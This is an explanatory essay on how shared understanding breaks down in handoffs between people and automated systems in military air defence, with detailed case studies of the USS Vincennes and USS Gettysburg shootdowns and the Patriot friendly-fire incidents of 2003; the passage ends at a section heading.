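# Failures of shared understanding in handoffs between people and AI systems in time-critical military decisions

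## What a handoff is, and what both sides must understand

In military command and control (the people, procedures and systems through which a commander directs forces), a handoff is the moment when control, information or a task passes between a person and a machine, or between people through a machine. A handoff can fail even when every word arrives intact. Suppose a ship's weapons operator queries her console about whether a bearing is "clear", meaning that no friendly aircraft lies along it. The software returns "clear", which its programmers defined as free of radar jamming. Nothing has malfunctioned and the log will show no error, but the operator now has a false belief about where friendly aircraft are, and perhaps a minute or two to discover it.

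A military unit responds to events through a decision loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Machines now do part of the work at each step, so handoffs between people and machines are frequent, sometimes seconds apart. Misunderstandings during handoffs have played a part in shootdowns of friendly and civilian aircraft, a collision at sea and false warnings of nuclear attack.

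A handoff may transfer control, information or intent. In a handoff of control, one party stops steering, aiming or tracking and another starts. Both need to know who controls what at every moment, and whoever takes over needs to know the condition of what they are taking over. An autopilot can hold an aircraft level while ice builds up on a wing, giving the crew no sign that it is compensating until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The crew then takes over an aircraft already in trouble. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) calls the result a "bumpy transfer of control".

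In a handoff of information, a machine gives a person something such as a radar symbol, an alarm or a written summary. The person needs to know what it represents in the world, how old it is, and what the machine would have shown if the situation were different. In a handoff of intent, a person gives a machine an order, a setting or a description of a target. The machine has only what the person entered. An officer who sends a drone to search a box on the map knows that a life raft just outside the box changes the job, but the drone will fly past the raft unless someone has set it up to respond to life rafts.

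One event often contains more than one of these. For example, a sailor reads out a four-digit track number (the label a combat system gives to an object it is following), and a colleague types it into another console to assign a weapon. The number carries information from a machine to one person and then another, and then carries intent from a person to a machine.

### Common ground

A handoff between people works because of common ground, which is what the parties to a joint task all know and know that the others know. The parties need both kinds of knowledge. If a gunner knows that a helicopter is friendly but its pilot can't tell whether the gunner knows, the pilot will still turn away.

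*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people build common ground in ordinary conversation. Each contribution has a presentation phase, in which the speaker says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the listener gives evidence of having understood it. In one transcript, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no. On this account, the man hadn't succeeded in asking his question until her query, his reply and her answer had shown them both that she understood it.

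Clark and Brennan distinguish four states a listener may be in: she didn't notice that anyone spoke, she noticed but didn't catch the words, she heard the words correctly, or she understood what the speaker meant by them. The operator who read "clear" read the word correctly but wrongly assumed that he also understood its intended meaning.

A grounding act is a move that checks or confirms understanding, such as a clarifying question, an acknowledgement or a repair of something that went wrong. Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence of understanding and don't just assume it when they see no signs of trouble. That evidence can be a nod or an "uh huh", a next remark that fits the last one, or continued attention, but a partner who says and does nothing hasn't provided it.

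People use different grounding techniques for different kinds of information. They repeat telephone numbers, names and addresses. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number they were given more than 70% of the time. Military personnel are drilled to do the same in the read-back, where the receiver repeats a message so that the sender can confirm or correct it. To make sure they are talking about the same person or object, people point or offer a second description ("Joe Wright, you mean?").

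Two people can agree on a label without agreeing on what it refers to. This difference is easy to miss, and it matters a good deal for machines that assign labels. For example, two operators can correctly read "track 2207" back to each other while the number refers to different aircraft on their two screens. The read-back confirms only the number, but a second description, such as "the one climbing away from the airfield?", would catch the error.

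All of this takes effort, so people try to understand one another only to a criterion "sufficient for current purposes", in Clark and Brennan's phrase, and to keep the combined work of speaker and listener as low as that criterion allows. Two partners may have different criteria, as when a father goes on testing whether his small son has understood an instruction long after the boy is satisfied. The effort also depends on the medium. An "okay" takes almost no effort in speech, where the listener can say it at the right instant, and more over a keyboard, where it may interrupt the other typist.

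### What a machine lacks as a partner

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extended this analysis from conversation to work in general. A relay runner can tell a teammate that the baton is coming with one shouted word, because training has taught the teammate the rest. But they stress that common ground is a process of testing and repairing, and that identical knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient. The recipient of a message has to attend to it, perceive its contents, understand them and act, and communication can fail at any of these steps.

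One of their examples applies directly to people who coordinate through a machine. Bob wants to follow Alice's car home from a party, and a third person arranges it. Bob is unsure whether Alice ever agreed to lead him, so when she turns down some side streets, he decides she is lost and stops following her. Alice circles back to look for him. Both had been told about the arrangement, but neither knew how the other had understood it. Two ships' crews who coordinate over a data link can be in much the same position.

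*Ten Challenges* lists four basic requirements for joint work. The parties must be able to predict one another, redirect one another, and maintain common ground. They must also enter into what the paper calls a Basic Compact, a mostly unspoken agreement to work together, repair misunderstandings when they surface, and give warning before dropping out. In 2004, the paper judged that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into such an agreement. Few machines could interpret an operator's pauses or haste, so most could not detect when she had the wrong idea. Machines that adapted to their users became harder to predict. Alarms with fixed thresholds tended to go off either too early and too often, or too late.

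When a system doesn't show who has noticed an event, people check with each other. At an Army exercise that the researchers watched, a critical event appeared on the large shared display, which gave no sign of who had seen it. The brigade commander, the most senior person in the room, telephoned a member of his staff to make sure that the staff member had seen it, a task that would normally fall to an aide.

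Some of this is out of date, because a language model can answer a question about its last answer, which no cockpit computer of 2004 could do. But being able to converse doesn't guarantee the habits that make conversation reliable. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin et al., 2026) cites experiments in which language models produced fewer grounding acts than people did. The paper sensibly uses "understands", when describing a software agent, to refer only to the representations the agent maintains and the actions it produces. By that definition, a machine "took" an order to mean something if it stored that meaning and acted on it, and whether it understood in any further sense makes no difference to the operator.

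Some researchers object to comparing AI systems to human partners at all. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word "teammate" misleads users about what they are dealing with, and he prefers terms such as "supertools", which make clear who is in charge. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) kept the word, arguing that people and AI systems can depend on each other's work as team members do, and that calling them a team doesn't make them equal in authority or ability. It acknowledged that AI systems at the time fell well short of being effective teammates.

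Shneiderman's worry is a serious one at a handoff. Someone who thinks of the console as a colleague will expect it to react as a colleague would to a question that makes no sense, and will take a prompt, fluent answer as a sign that the question was a good one. The committee's own conditions support this worry. It expects teams of people and machines to outperform either alone only if the people can understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions based on its input, and control it in time.

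### Knowing what is happening, and agreeing on what it means

Better displays can improve situational awareness, but a handoff also requires shared understanding. Richard Farnell, a US Army officer who writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point, defines situational awareness as knowing what is happening. Shared understanding includes agreement on what it means and how to respond. For example, two officers may watch the same aircraft turn towards their ship, and one may think it is attacking while the other thinks the pilot is lost. A sharper radar picture won't settle their disagreement, because they already agree on what the aircraft is doing.

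In Farnell's larger example, an adversary declares a three-day exclusion zone around an island chain, and planners ask an AI system for the best course of action before they have settled which political aims are at stake and how much risk of escalation is acceptable. The answer may be technically sound but rest on a single service's assumptions, which the other services then read differently. Farnell argues from experience and offers no measurements. His main historical evidence is the speed of the 1991 campaign against Iraq, which he credits more to common doctrine and habits of thought than to technology. The speed of one lopsided war could have many other explanations, but the distinction itself doesn't depend on that history.

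The terms overlap. In Mica Endsley's older usage, which Lindley and colleagues follow, situation awareness includes what events mean and what may happen next. For handoffs, the narrow sense, which covers only the facts, is more useful because it separates two problems with different solutions. Another sensor can supply a missing fact, but a difference in interpretation persists until someone suspects it exists and asks about it.

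### Modes, surprises and bias

Much of the evidence on how such differences arise comes from airliners. A mode is a machine state that determines what a given input or display means. A mode error is an action that would be right in a different mode but is wrong in the current one.

On the early Airbus A320, for example, pilots used the same knob and display window to set either the angle of descent, in degrees, or the vertical speed, in feet per minute. A push-button switched between the two modes. If a pilot entered 3.3 degrees in angle mode, the aircraft would descend at about 800 feet per minute at 140 knots. In vertical-speed mode, the same two digits commanded 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast. In 1988, an A320 approaching Gatwick nearly landed three miles short of the runway after its crew set up a three-degree path while the aircraft was in vertical-speed mode.

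An automation surprise occurs when a machine does something its operator did not expect, usually because the operator misjudged what mode it was in or why it was acting as it did. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, restate an account they had published with Charles Billings the year before. In that account, a gap opens between what the crew believes the automation will do and what it is set to do. The cause can be a mode error or an indirect mode change, in which the system switches state by itself because of its internal logic, its sensors or earlier input. The gap may go unnoticed for a while. Surprises are most likely when the system acts without having just been given a command, the crew does not fully understand how it works, and the feedback about what it is doing and will do next is weak.

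Crews mostly noticed the gap when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying past the point where it should have begun to descend, rather than from their displays. There was often still time to recover, and Woods and Sarter say that most of these episodes ended without significant consequences because pilots are skilled at catching them. An airliner that misses its descent point can descend a little later, but the crew of a missile battery may not have the same chance to recover, because the first unexpected behaviour they see may be a launch.

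People have long disputed who is at fault in such cases. Designers told Woods and Sarter that the equipment had "performed as designed" and that the people had behaved erratically. Others blamed too much automation. Woods and Sarter reject both answers and treat the surprise as a breakdown of coordination between crew and machine, since the crew acted reasonably from their own point of view and the machine followed its own logic. In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) still found two incompatible approaches in the research. One measures an individual's thinking against a norm, and the other studies how people make sense of events together with their equipment. An investigator who takes the first approach will tend to recommend more training and vigilance, while one who takes the second will examine the knob's design.

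Automation bias, a separate problem, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. A biased operator may never realize that something is wrong, as she would after a surprise, because she has stopped comparing the output with anything else. People can also make the reverse error. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) warn in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* that a lack of time for deliberation can lead people to reject sound advice as uncritically as they accept bad advice.

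### Five minutes

The less time people have, the fewer of these checks they make. Suppose, for example, that a radar contact appears 40 nautical miles from a ship and closes at 360 knots, or six nautical miles a minute. If the crew's last safe shot comes when the contact is 10 miles away, they have five minutes while it covers the first 30 miles. These figures and the times for each step below are invented.

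| Step | Seconds needed | Seconds left | Distance of contact (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact appears | 0 | 300 | 40 |
| Notice it | 30 | 270 | 37 |
| Rebuild the picture: what it is, where it came from, who else is nearby | 90 | 180 | 28 |
| Ask: query another ship, or call the aircraft by radio | 60 | 120 | 22 |
| Check that the answer concerns this contact and means what it seems to mean | 45 | 75 | 17.5 |
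| Decide and fire | 45 | 30 | 13 |

That leaves half a minute to spare, which a faster contact or a delay in noticing it can eliminate. At 540 knots, the contact covers the same 30 miles in 200 seconds. Noticing, rebuilding the picture and firing still take 165 seconds, leaving 35 seconds for asking and checking, which need 105. At the original speed, a busy operator who takes two minutes to notice the contact has 45 seconds for asking and checking.

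When a crew is short of time, asking and checking are the only steps it can skip and still fire on time. Somebody has to notice the contact first, the crew needs some picture of the situation, even a poor one, to decide at all, and it can't fire without going through the firing sequence. A crew would immediately notice that it had skipped the firing sequence, but nothing on the console looks wrong after a skipped check, so the crew may not learn of its mistake until an inquiry.

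A real crew would save some time by doing several of these things in parallel, but other pressures tighten the time budget. Woods and Sarter describe an escalation principle in which the faster and stranger events become, the more monitoring and communication people need to cope, so the demand for grounding rises as the time for it runs out. According to Neerincx and colleagues, time pressure limits the chance to consult others and narrows attention to whatever stands out most, and people may decide on less evidence. A NATO working group cited by the National Academies included time to engage with a system and alter its behaviour among its five conditions for meaningful human control. By that standard, an operator with 35 seconds and a fire button has only limited control.

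Stopping to ask is not always the right choice for a crew. If the contact is hostile, they may lose the ship in the minute it takes to ask a question, and the enemy may be counting on that delay. It is better to settle meanings before any contact appears, when a delay does no harm, and much of the design work in this field aims to do that.

### Rules, trained models and language models

How fully people can settle a signal's meaning in advance depends on the type of machine. Military handoffs involve three types, and each can produce a different kind of mismatch between how the machine uses a signal and how its user understands it.

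Rule-based automation follows rules its programmers wrote. A display may mark a contact as a threat whenever the contact's speed, height and heading fall within certain limits. The mark shows only that those conditions hold, but a tired officer may take it to mean that somebody is trying to kill him. People can discover this discrepancy because the rule is written in the code and perhaps in a manual, though few would have time to check with three minutes left to decide. The combat systems and warning computers of the 1980s worked this way, and calling them AI would suggest a flexibility they didn't have.

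A machine-learning system learns its categories from examples, so an image classifier has no written rule for separating "launcher" from "lorry" that anyone could look up. The label "launcher" means that the image resembles pictures people tagged as launchers, which cover only certain lighting and angles. An operator may read a score of 0.9 beside the label as "right nine times in ten", but that reading is justified only if someone has tested the system on images like the ones it now receives and found it to be that accurate at that score.

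People and language models communicate in ordinary sentences, which makes a mismatch harder to see than it is with a symbol or a score. A staff officer who types "nearby units" has a distance in mind. The model's confidently worded answer will fit some distance, but not necessarily hers, and the model may not prompt her to specify one. Mismatches can also develop over time. Lindley and colleagues point out that goals and plans can remain in an AI agent's working files after their significance for the work has changed. For example, an instruction to treat a road as the enemy's supply route may still be in those files the morning after refugees have begun to use it.

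## Two Aegis cruisers that misidentified aircraft: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight across the Persian Gulf to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them, but it had climbed steadily since take-off, and the ship's computers had recorded the climb. In December 2024, the crew of another cruiser, Gettysburg, mistook a US Navy jet for an incoming missile and shot it down.

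Both ships had Aegis, a rule-based combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. The main public record of the Vincennes case is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). It contains a report by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and comments by General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed it.

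### What the crew could see

A cruiser's crew fights from the combat information center, a dark room full of consoles. On Vincennes, the captain and his senior officers faced four large screens, each 42 inches square. Each ship or aircraft appeared as a symbol with a line showing its course and speed. The large screens could not show altitude in real time. To see a contact's altitude, an operator had to select, or "hook", its symbol with a trackball or type its track number on a keypad. A small panel on the console then listed the contact's speed, altitude, range and any reply to an IFF query, a coded radio signal that helps tell friendly aircraft from others.

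Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as having that capability, and the radar operators could not even judge a contact's size. If the tag beside a symbol read "F-14", someone in the room had put it there.

### From take-off to launch

Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport used by both military and civilian aircraft. The table follows Fogarty's timeline. Times are in GMT, three and a half hours behind Iranian time, and ranges are in nautical miles from Vincennes.

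| Time | Range | Recorded altitude (feet) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 | Taking off | Flight 655 departs 27 minutes late. An operator on Vincennes labels it "unknown, assumed enemy". |
| 0648 | 44 | 2,500 | An Iranian P-3 patrol aircraft, 64 miles to the west, answers a challenge and promises to stay clear. |
| 0649 | 40 | 4,000 | Vincennes sends Flight 655 a first radio warning and gets no answer. |
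| 0650 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF reply and a possible F-14. One of the ship's two main guns jams. |
| 0651 | 29 | 7,000 | Vincennes tells the task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. He agrees but tells the ship to warn it first. |
| 0652 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds his fire. The crew point a fire-control radar at the aircraft. |
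| 0653 | 16 | 11,230 | The frigate Sides sends a warning. Reports that the aircraft is descending reach the captain. |
| 0654 | 10 | 12,950 | The captain turns the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner eight miles away, at 13,500 feet. |

The aircraft took about five minutes to close from 40 miles to 10, and the crew had roughly that long to notice, ask, check and fire. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible air threat only about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. When one gun jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, and books and loose equipment fell off the consoles.

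### A reply from the airfield

The F-14 label began at about 0650, when the identification supervisor saw an IFF reply in Mode II, which only military aircraft use. The reply carried the code 1100, which US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. From take-off until the missiles hit, Flight 655 replied with the code 6760 in Mode III, the civilian mode, which any aircraft can use.

Fogarty concluded that the reply had come from somewhere else. The supervisor had hooked the airliner as it took off and left it hooked for almost 90 seconds. His IFF equipment accepted replies only from within a certain area, which an operator had to move by hand to follow the hooked aircraft. As the airliner flew towards the ship, the supervisor thought he was querying it, but his queries were still going to the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far, so a military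 aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered.

The tactical information coordinator repeated the query and got only a Mode III reply, the kind civilian aircraft give. A Mode II reply could indicate a military aircraft, but the ship's main computers never held one for this aircraft. Still, the Mode III reply did little to clear it, because Iranian military aircraft also used that mode and sometimes followed airline routes.

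The supervisor then announced the label over the internal voice circuits, and an operator tagged the symbol "F-14" on the large screen. The officer who advised the captain on air defence reported an F-14 by radio to the task force commander, who had no data link and so couldn't check. The duty officer on Sides first heard "F-14" from Vincennes. Within about a minute, people on two ships and at headquarters had the identification and knew that the others had it too. Their seemingly well-established common ground came entirely from one brief reading on one console.

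Some of the crew tried to check what the aircraft was. According to *The Fog of War*, an official Navy history (Cox, 2018), the officer coordinating air defence had a sailor look through the airline timetable. The sailor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the timetable crossed a time zone and the flight was late. Another officer noticed that the aircraft was climbing, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand, which showed the officer only that he had heard, and nobody followed up.

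The radio warnings failed in a similar way. Vincennes first addressed an "unidentified Iranian aircraft" by its course, speed and altitude, and later an "Iranian fighter" and an "Iranian F-14". An airline captain who heard the last two would have had no reason to think they were meant for him. Fogarty judged that the pilot probably wasn't listening to the distress frequency anyway, because he was busy with the climb and with two sets of air traffic controllers. A U.S. Naval Institute article published five years later notes that the Navy itself told the international aviation authorities that one warning was unmistakably meant for the airliner. Sides sent that warning 40 seconds before the launch, and it quoted the airliner's IFF code.

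Rogers counted the aircraft's silence as evidence of hostile intent. But a crew that gets no answer can't tell whether the pilot refused to reply, didn't realise the message was for him, or never heard it. Fogarty recommended that future warnings include the aircraft's IFF code, but Crist rejected this because he thought the task force's own revised wording was good enough.

### How 4474 came to mean another aircraft

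The aircraft's track number changed while the crew were trying to identify it. The fullest account is Dotterway's *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School that draws on interviews with Rogers.

US and allied ships shared tracks over a data link so that everyone could refer to an aircraft by the same four-digit number. Each ship assigned numbers from its own block, which was 4400 to 4576 for Vincennes and 3400 to 3576 for Sides. Both ships detected Flight 655 at almost the same moment. Vincennes gave it the number 4474. Sides entered it as 4130, which was outside its block, then briefly dropped off the link and entered the aircraft again as 4131 after rejoining.

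The airliner now had two track numbers. The Aegis software compared tracks that arrived over the link with the ship's own, and when two matched, it kept the link's number and released the ship's for reuse. On Vincennes, the airliner became 4131, and 4474 was free for another contact. This routine was sensible because it stopped a single aircraft from appearing as two and let a ship follow more contacts than it had numbers for. But it didn't alert the operators when it changed a number. The computer also gave the airliner a storage number that stayed the same from first detection to impact, but the operators couldn't see it.

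Meanwhile the destroyer Spruance, outside the Gulf, had given the number 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack jet. The British destroyer Manchester then joined the data link that Vincennes was using, which added the A-6's track to the link. So 4474 reappeared on Vincennes, assigned to a different aircraft more than 100 miles away.

As the airliner neared 20 miles, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" Somebody typed the four digits on a keypad instead of hooking the symbol on the screen. The console displayed the A-6, and the answer came back that 4474 was descending from 12,000 feet at about 450 knots, which was true of the A-6. Every step had worked as designed, except that Sides and Spruance had used irregular numbers. A second description, such as "the one from Bandar Abbas", might have caught the error, but reading the digits back would not have.

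### What the captain of Sides assumed

Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes, and its captain, David Carlson, had much the same picture over the data link. Cox writes that Carlson thought the contact was an airliner but didn't pass on his view because he assumed the cruiser's radar gave better information.

Carlson gave the U.S. Naval Institute's writer a slightly different account. He judged that the aircraft was not a threat, but he still thought it might be an F-14. It was slow and climbing, it gave off no radar signals, and he knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship. When he heard Rogers announce that he would shoot at 20 miles, he went through the evidence again and thought, "He must know something I don't know."

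Carlson could reasonably think that Vincennes, with a far more powerful radar and an intelligence team on board, had information he lacked. But the extra information Rogers had was a mistaken IFF reply and, shortly afterwards, a false report that the aircraft was diving. Carlson had a correct reading of the altitude and didn't report it. His silence probably looked like agreement to anyone on Vincennes who thought about Sides.

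Sides also had the information that would have settled the question, because specialists in Carlson's combat information center had recognised the airliner's code. Two of them told Fogarty's investigators that they had identified the aircraft as a "Haj" flight, the crews' name for this regular service, and one said they had told the duty officer, who didn't remember hearing it. Carlson learned of it only after the launch. He later accepted some responsibility, saying that if he had pushed for a re-evaluation and his men had come forward, he might have called Rogers back.

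### How far the record supports the explanation

Fogarty blamed the people reporting to the captain rather than the number change. He found that the radar and the airliner's own transponder had both recorded a continuous climb, that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer data alone. After consulting a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed, he concluded that stress, fixation on a task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. On this account, the tactical information coordinator had decided that the aircraft was an F-14 and fitted what he saw to that belief, which the investigation called "scenario fulfillment".

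Crist added that the coordinator's panel must have shown the aircraft climbing while he reported, and eventually shouted, that it was diving. The captain's air-defence adviser had a similar panel in front of him but passed the reports on without looking at it. He said afterwards, "I had no reason to doubt them." This was nearly the opposite of automation bias, because experienced officers believed a colleague instead of the machine, which was right.

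Scenario fulfilment can explain why someone holds on to a belief, but not how he arrives at a particular number. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator may have called out only the range, which was falling by a mile roughly every ten seconds, and that his listeners may have taken it for altitude in thousands of feet. Alternatively, the coordinator may have mixed up the range and altitude on his panel. He remembered the aircraft at 11,000 feet when it was 15 miles away, which was correct, and at 10,000 feet at 10 miles, which was almost 3,000 feet too low.

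The best evidence for the number change is in Fogarty's timeline. At 0652 an operator hooked track 4474 for five seconds. The number then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles to the south-east, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. So the number had moved to another aircraft, and somebody on Vincennes looked it up in the minute when Rogers says he asked about it. Fogarty nonetheless ruled out a mix-up over the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. But the number in question is 4474, which two aircraft had used one after the other.

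Some of the crew's memories fit as well. One operator remembered the aircraft at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away, and then descending. Its recorded altitude at that range was 8,400 feet, but the A-6 was very close to 12,000. He had reported the descent over an internal circuit without giving a track number, so his listeners couldn't tell which aircraft he was looking at. Two other men remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots near the end, when the airliner was doing about 380. But memories of speed were generally poor. A man on Sides recalled 480 knots at 3,500 feet, when the airliner can't have been doing much more than 300.

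Other parts of the record cast doubt on the story, or at least on whether it is complete. The captain's question and its answer come from Rogers, who had an obvious interest in such an explanation. Neither appears in the public timeline, though that version has many deletions. Fogarty also found that the altitudes Rogers heard over the main command circuit were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away, but Rogers said he heard a false one when it was around 20 miles away. The A-6's track, 4474, dropped out of the ship's computers 40 seconds after the operator hooked it. By Crowe's estimate, the coordinator began reporting a descent shortly after 0653:45, when the A-6 was already gone from the system, so the coordinator can't have been reading its altitude.

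Several men remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matches neither the airliner's altitude as it approached nor the one recorded for the A-6. Fogarty traced at least one of these memories to 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreckage was falling through 7,800 feet.

Dotterway tried to settle the matter statistically by dividing 18 altitudes that crew members remembered into those reasonably close to the recorded figures and those far off. The accurate memories fit a climbing aircraft and the inaccurate ones a descending aircraft, so she concluded that the crew had been following two aircraft. The method can't really show this. Memories selected because they agree with a climbing aircraft will show a climb. The remaining errors grew as the launch approached, so they would look like a descent whatever caused them. Her account of how the number moved is much more convincing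 than her scatter plots.

The U.S. Naval Institute's article points out that Rogers had announced he would fire at 20 miles before he asked about 4474, so the answer can't have prompted that decision. But he didn't fire at 20 miles. He waited for more than a minute, and a report of a dive could still have affected whether he fired.

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the reported dive mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe called the altitude error the most puzzling mistake, but doubted that correcting it would have changed the outcome, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack. He also thought that without the F-14 label, the contact would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it in much the same way. Rogers told Dotterway that the number change was part of the explanation.

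It seems that the track number moved to another aircraft and that a crew member looked up the wrong one as a result. This probably contributed to at least one early report of a descent. The reports in the last half-minute must have had another cause, and Fogarty's suggestions are as plausible as any. Cox presents the track-number explanation as fact, which the evidence doesn't justify.

None of this explains why the crew had so little time. Fogarty discussed the time pressure at length but accepted it as part of the situation. The U.S. Naval Institute's article argues that Rogers caused much of it by chasing the gunboats at top speed for half an hour, and that a slower approach would have given him time to sort out a second, descending track. Cox confirms that Vincennes had crossed into Iranian waters against standing orders. In 1992 Crowe told Congress that the gunboats had turned towards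 the cruiser at 0642, a minute after Rogers got permission to fire on them.

Fogarty recommended giving crews the option of showing altitude on the large screens and looking into a mode in which the IFF query would follow the hooked aircraft. These changes would have helped with the mistaken reports that the aircraft was descending and that it was an F-14, but neither would have shown anyone that track number 4474 had become 4131. The Navy later funded research into decision-support systems for crews under this sort of pressure.

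### Gettysburg, December 2024

The Navy released its investigation of the Gettysburg shootdown on 4 December 2025, together with reports on three other accidents during the same deployment (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment*, 2025). The shootdown took place over the Red Sea in the early hours of 22 December 2024, as F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman from strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement. Gettysburg, which was operating with the carrier, launched two SM-2 anti-aircraft missiles, according to The Washington Times (2025).

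The Gettysburg's crew thought they were under attack from Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. They fired at two of the jets and targeted a third without firing, according to a Business Insider report republished by Ubiratã Online. One missile narrowly missed its target and the other destroyed an F/A-18F. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) recounts that the pilot of the destroyed jet saw the missile rise into the night sky as he descended towards the carrier. He and his crewmate ejected and survived.

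A jet landing on a carrier and a missile attacking the ships around it both fly towards the fleet and lose height. Radar alone may not distinguish them in time, so a cruiser's crew relies on other evidence. The jet's transponder should answer an IFF query, the data link should carry its position, and the carrier's crew should know roughly when and where to expect it. A cruiser's crew can mistake a friendly jet for a missile only if they lack this evidence, have it wrong or disregard it.

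*Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes a rapid series of missteps on top of a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. When equipment fails often, missing data is hard to interpret. If a contact shows no friendly reply, the display looks the same whether the contact is an enemy missile, a friendly jet's transponder is off, or the cruiser's receiver has stopped working. An officer with good reason to trust the equipment can treat the missing reply as grounds for suspicion. If the equipment has been breaking down for weeks, he can infer very little from it and needs to ask somebody else.

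On Gettysburg, those exchanges between people were weak too. In a summary reprinted by Seawaves, the Navy blamed a lack of integrated training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier strike group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and continuing to do so, when a superior is about to make a mistake. The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" on Vincennes had begun to do this, but he was answered with a raised hand and the matter went no further. The Navy also has a code word, "Bittersweet", for warning that friendly forces may be about to fire on each other. According to Seck, commanders saw the danger too late to use it.

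The two investigations judged the captains very differently. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. If *Navy Reports Fault Training, Maintenance and Leadership in USS Truman Mishaps*, a digest from the news aggregator Particle.news, is accurate, the Gettysburg investigators found the captain's decision to fire neither reasonable nor prudent and criticised an overreliance on systems. An order to trust the display above all else might have saved the airliner in 1988, because the display was right and the people were wrong, but it would have been bad advice on Gettysburg.

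The two crews also needed different checks. Rogers and his operator used the same number for different aircraft, so a second description could have helped them. It would not have helped the Gettysburg crew, who were wrong about what the contact was. They lacked a fact that the carrier was well placed to supply, and they treated its absence as a sign of attack. Rogers had done something similar when his target gave off no radar signals, reasoning that an F-14 can fly with its radar off.

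## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets within ten days, killing three airmen. Like the Gettysburg crew two decades later, they thought they were firing at missiles. The Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system. Like Aegis, it uses rule-based automation, but the Army relied more on the Patriot's automatic functions than the Navy did on those of Aegis. In the second shootdown, an order to bring launchers to "ready" caused them to fire because of the mode the system was in.

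### How a battery classifies a track and fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station for the crew and several launchers. When the radar detects an object, the computer compares its speed, location and flight path with stored criteria for different kinds of threat. It also takes account of any reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, and a missing reply counts towards a hostile classification. The crew see a symbol for the category the computer has assigned.

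*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the crew's options. They can identify tracks themselves or leave that to the computer. In semi-automatic engagement mode, the computer picks out and ranks the threats, but a person must authorise every shot. In automatic mode, it fires at any threat that meets the set criteria unless somebody stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight. If the operator is distracted and does nothing, the battery will fire only if it is in automatic mode.

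Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, he reports that an engineer at the main contractor told him the company had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, where the sky is crowded and objects are easier to confuse. Hawley calls the automatic mode's rules "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. The mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it was under way.

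When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode. Upgrades from 1988 added a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic to fire at Iraqi Scuds. Hawley heard of several close calls with friendly aircraft, but the Army was very pleased with the system after the war. The military and the manufacturer claimed success rates of up to 80%, but congressional auditors later credited the Patriot with no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of a 2004 news report. By 2002, official Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

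### The Tornado

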